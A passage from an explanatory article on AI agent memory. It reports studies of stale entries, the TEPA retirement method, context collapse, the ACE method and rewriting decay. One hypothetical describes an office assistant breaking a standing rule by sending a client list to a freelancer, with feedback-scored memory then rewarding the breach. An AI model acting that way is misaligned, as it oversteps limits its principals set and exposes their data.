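| Clears itself after the agent detects failures | 79.6% |
| Clears itself at the exact moment of the change | 81.2% |
| TEPA: retires entries that evidence contradicts | 95.0% |

The agent without memory sometimes picked the right tool, while the agent with append-only memory kept following an old entry that had become bad advice. Searching the memory for relevant entries didn't help, because the old entry was still about this kind of task.

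In this test, last-write-wins memory saved only successes. While the agent followed the old entry, it kept failing, so it had no new success to overwrite the entry with. On MemoryAgentBench, where the input states each new fact outright, last-write-wins and TEPA both scored 89.0%, against 58.3% for append-only memory. Plain overwriting is therefore enough when somebody tells the office assistant about a new address, but it can fail when the only sign of a change is that something has stopped working.

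Zhou and colleagues also work out when memory does more harm than good. Suppose an outdated entry reaches the model with probability ξ, and the model then follows it with probability η. The entry adds at least ξη to the error rate, compared with a memory that has only the current fact. If the entries that are still correct improve success by *b*, the agent would do better with no memory whenever

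```
ξη > b
```

Everything in a memory block is sent to the model at every call, including outdated lines. If the model follows an outdated line 40% of the time, and the rest of the block raises success on the same tasks by only 30 percentage points, the agent would be better off without the block.

### How TEPA retires an entry

TEPA stores each entry under a key, such as a type of task or a particular user preference. Two entries conflict if they have the same key and different values. For each entry the harness counts the observations that support it (*s*) and those that contradict it (*f*), and estimates how likely it is to be valid:

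```
q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)
```

The harness retires the entry if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the entry's recent success rate falls below 34% after at least three outcomes. The second condition matters most for entries with a long good record. After ten supporting observations and no contradictions, *q* is 0.92, and it would take 25 contradictions to bring it below 0.3. If the recent window covers three outcomes, two failures are enough to meet the second condition. A retired entry goes into an archive that the model doesn't normally see, where a person can inspect it. New evidence can bring its value back into use.

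Without the retirement step, TEPA scored 21.1% during the reversal, so the step is essential, but it may not account for the whole gain. TEPA also beat the memory that cleared itself at the exact moment of the change, which suggests that TEPA both dropped the old tool and learned the new one more quickly.

The 21% and 31% figures are also weak evidence of how a language model would behave, because fixed programs made the choices in this test. A model that reads an old and a new entry together might work out which is current. In the MemoryAgentBench test, where a language model gave the answers, append-only memory was worse than overwriting but still useful.

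Another test, on user preferences, produced less favorable results for memory in general. After the preferences reversed, append-only memory scored 13.8%, compared with 83.7% for no memory. A version of TEPA that tries out entries before adopting them scored 91.0% over all phases, which was statistically indistinguishable from the score with no memory. The current session already contained the user's latest feedback, so an old profile added little.

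TEPA also depends on accurate keys. With 20% of the keys corrupted, success during the reversal fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. A deadline has an obvious key, but it is hard to say which key "Dry and brief" belongs under, or whether "Greet new colleagues by name" contradicts it. On the longest MemoryAgentBench input, TEPA answered none of the questions correctly, while append-only memory answered 35% correctly. Those runs used at most 100 questions, but they suggest that removing entries can also remove information needed to answer a question.

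### Context collapse

An agent could avoid leaving old entries behind by rewriting its whole store after each task, but *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used a method called Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which the model keeps a collection of tips and rewrites it at each step, on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment and other apps.

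| | Size of the store (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No store | 0 | 63.7 |
| Step 60 | 18,282 | 66.7 |
| Step 61 | 122 | 57.1 |

*Agentic Context Engineering* describes a case in which a single update removed more than 99% of the stored text, and accuracy fell below what the model achieved with no store. The paper calls this context collapse and attributes it to the model's tendency to compress a long text when asked to rewrite it. This is one case study, so it doesn't show how often collapse happens. On the full standard test, Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 65.5, slightly better than the model with no store.

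A size limit like Letta's wouldn't have prevented the collapse, because it sets a maximum length for a block but no minimum. A harness could hold back any rewrite that removes more than, say, a third of the text until a person has reviewed it.

*Agentic Context Engineering* proposes a remedy called ACE, a system that keeps the store as a list of short items and never asks a model to rewrite it. Each item has an identifier, a line or two of content, and counters for how often it proved helpful or harmful. One model call attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the result, and a third turns those lessons into new items. Ordinary code then merges the new items into the list, so the wording of an existing item doesn't change unless an edit concerns it. A later step removes near-duplicates.

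The best evidence for itemised edits comes from ACE, which completed 67.3% of AppWorld's standard tasks when it rewrote the whole store and 76.2% when it edited individual items. Itemised edits therefore account for 8.9 of the 12.5 percentage points that ACE gained over the same model with no store.

ACE depends on feedback about whether an item helped. In AppWorld, the agent can see whether its code ran. In a financial labelling test where the agent learned as it went and never saw correct answers, ACE scored 67.3%, below the model's 70.7% without it. Standing instructions are likely to get similarly poor feedback. If the office assistant breaks the rule and sends the client list to a freelancer, the email tool reports success. If it follows the rule, the task remains unfinished, and a system that scores items by results might mark the rule as harmful.

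### A deadline and an exception in one block

Suppose the office assistant keeps a writable block of notes on the annual audit:

```
VERSION 1
- Audit papers are due on 28 June.
- Send audit updates to all staff, except anything about pay.

In version 2 of the memory block, the auditor has brought the deadline for audit papers forward from 28 June to 14 June. The block includes the new date but still lists the old one. It also contains the instruction to send audit updates to all staff, except anything about pay.

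VERSION 3    the assistant tidies the block
- Audit papers are due on 14 June.
- Send audit updates to all staff.
```

In version 2, the assistant has added the new date without removing the old one. Neither line shows when it was written, so the model has no good way to choose between them. If it tells a colleague who asks about the papers that the deadline is 28 June, the papers will be two weeks late.

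Version 3 fixes the deadline and looks like an improvement, but it has lost the exception about pay. The next time the auditor asks about salaries, the assistant may send the question to the whole company. An exception is easy to lose in a rewrite because the sentence still reads well without it. The loss is also harder to notice than a context collapse because the block is only a little shorter.

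Replacing "28 June" with "14 June" in version 1, for example using Letta's `memory_replace`, would have avoided both problems. Keeping the general rule in the read-only rules block would also have preserved the exception.

### Later tests of rewriting

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that memory can also decay gradually. They took 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles, that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model then went through the puzzles one at a time, with the correct solutions in front of it, and updated a set of written lessons after each. By the tenth round, it solved about half of the same puzzles when it used its lessons. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the main text gives 54% as the share it still solved.)

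The solutions were correct, which rules out bad experience as the cause. Frequent rewriting is a more likely cause, because a version that wrote its lessons from all the puzzles in one pass still solved every puzzle. When the lessons were updated repeatedly, later updates built on the mistakes in earlier ones. One mechanism the paper identifies is that a lesson can lose the conditions under which it applies, much as the audit rule lost its exception.

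In another test, coding agents had full control over their memory and could inspect, revise or delete anything in it.

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined. Two ended below their starting point, one returned to it, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept part of its gain. An operator who tests an agent's memory for a week might therefore see only the improvement.

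The study also tested ACE, with mixed results. On AppWorld with Qwen3.5-27B, ACE completed 76% of tasks when it had correct answers to learn from and 65% when it didn't. The model completed 66% with no memory and 73% with plain records of earlier attempts in its context. With GPT-5-mini, ACE did worse than no memory even when it had correct answers (10% against 14%). ACE's itemised edits prevent a sudden collapse, but the items can still be poor.

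A different weakness is that editing a store item by item doesn't protect other texts that a model regenerates from it. In a test reported in *SpecForge* (2026), which presents a competing method, ACE kept an itemised list of lessons about how to describe pieces of software, but used that list to rewrite all the descriptions at once. One such rewrite spoiled descriptions that had been fully correct, and the overall score fell from 0.670 to 0.604.

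There is also evidence that rewriting can help, and that a memory store can become useless if it is never reorganised. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent with text memory ended with 76% recall when it rewrote its memory and 14% when it never did. The experiment covered only three histories, and it measured recall but did not test whether rules kept their exceptions.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that agents that could keep raw records of their work were about twice as accurate as agents that had to turn everything into lessons. A memory block is too small for raw records, but the harness can store them elsewhere. The results suggest that when a block needs a thorough rewrite, the agent should work from the original messages rather than from its last rewrite. For the audit block, the model would then see the manager's full sentence again, including the exception.

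### Extracted facts or the full history?

If extracted notes lose details and go out of date, an operator might prefer to give the model the whole conversation every time. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) compared the two approaches in *Beyond the Context Window*. They tested extracted notes with Mem0, a memory framework. A small model, GPT-5-nano, extracted short facts from each conversation and stored them in a database. For every question, the harness retrieved the 20 closest facts and GPT-5-mini answered from them. To test the other approach, they gave the answering model the full history.

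| Benchmark | Average history (tokens) | Extracted facts | Full history, GPT-5-mini | Full history, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 15,966 | 57.7% | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| PersonaMem v2 | 22,997 | 62.5% | 69.8% | 60.5% |
| LongMemEval | 101,601 | 49.0% | 82.4% | 48.2% |

The same model scored higher on all three benchmarks when it answered from the full history instead of extracted facts, by 33 to 35 percentage points on two of them. GPT-OSS-120B did no better with the full LongMemEval histories than GPT-5-mini did with extracted facts, so a long history helps only a model that can handle it. GPT-5-mini also judged the answers, which may have biased the scores towards its own.

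The gap was smallest on PersonaMem v2, which tests whether answers stay consistent with the user's preferences and habits. Such facts are short and stable, so extraction preserves them well. As in MemGPT's test of opening messages, "persona" here means facts about a person, not the agent's own character.

In one failure, a user said she did yoga twice a week and later said three times. The memory system retrieved only the earlier fact and answered "twice a week". The model with the full history answered correctly because it could read both statements in order. Unlike a loose collection of facts, a dated record gives a model a way to tell which fact is current.

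Keeping the full history costs more in the long run. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculated the total cost per user for a history of about 100,000 tokens, assuming a 90% discount on cached text from the second question on.

| Questions asked | Extracted facts | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0450 | $0.0265 |
| 5 | $0.0502 | $0.0408 |
| 10 | $0.0568 | $0.0588 |
| 20 | $0.0700 | $0.0947 |

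Most of the cost of the first approach is extracting the facts, and each question after that costs about a tenth of a cent. This approach becomes cheaper at the tenth question. With a 30,000-token history, that happens at the 13th question, and with 500,000 tokens, at the ninth.

These figures depend heavily on the cache. If an office assistant's cache expires between messages, every question costs the full $0.0265, and extracted facts are cheaper from the second question. But the calculation leaves out upkeep, because the system stored the whole history once, before the first question, and never had to add or correct a fact. An office that changes its deadlines every week would have to pay for further extraction and deal with the mistakes that come with it.

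Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, tested memory that has to change, using 20 simulated users whose preferences and ways of working evolve over 25 sessions each. In sessions that required tool use, agents succeeded 12% of the time with Mem0, 21% with the full history and 22% with Claude Code's own file-based memory. An agent given the correct memories succeeded 84% of the time, so most of the failures came from memory rather than an inability to do the work.

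Many of the failures involved a connection between two memories, such as a user's new preference and a procedure that should have changed with it. Their share rose from 60% in early sessions to 73% in late ones. The office assistant, for example, could record that the manager now wants totals first but fail to update the saved procedure for the monthly report, which still puts them last.

An operator can also keep current facts in a memory block and the full conversation in searchable storage, as MemGPT does. The persona and rules are short enough to store word for word, and extracting them would only risk losing a condition.

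### Research on correcting and deleting

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on stored state. They followed stored items from observation and writing, through retrieval and use, to updating, forgetting, auditing and rollback (restoring an earlier state). They found that research concentrates on accumulating and retrieving state, with less work on governing it, repairing it or giving it up. They call rollback the rarest capability. Because the researchers surveyed a selected set of works and used their own classification, the survey is better evidence of the general imbalance than of any exact proportion.

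*Always-On Agents* finds that even researchers who study updates pay little attention to whether a correction reaches everything derived from the old entry. The assistant might have copied the June deadline into a conversation summary, a calendar entry and an email to the bookkeeper. Correcting the audit block changes none of these, and the assistant could later read the summary and write the old date back into the block.

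Deletion is also often incomplete, because it only hides an entry from retrieval. TEPA does this on purpose. Archiving old deadlines is harmless, but merely hiding the entry would be inadequate if a colleague asked the assistant to forget something about her health.

The survey also proposes a test, so far only a pilot, that scores whether a system changes and repairs its state correctly, rather than scoring its answers as is usual. Under such a test, restoring the lost exception in the audit block would be the easy part if the harness had kept version 1. The manager would also need to find the emails the assistant had sent while the exception was missing, which would require a record of which version of the block was in the context when the assistant sent each email.
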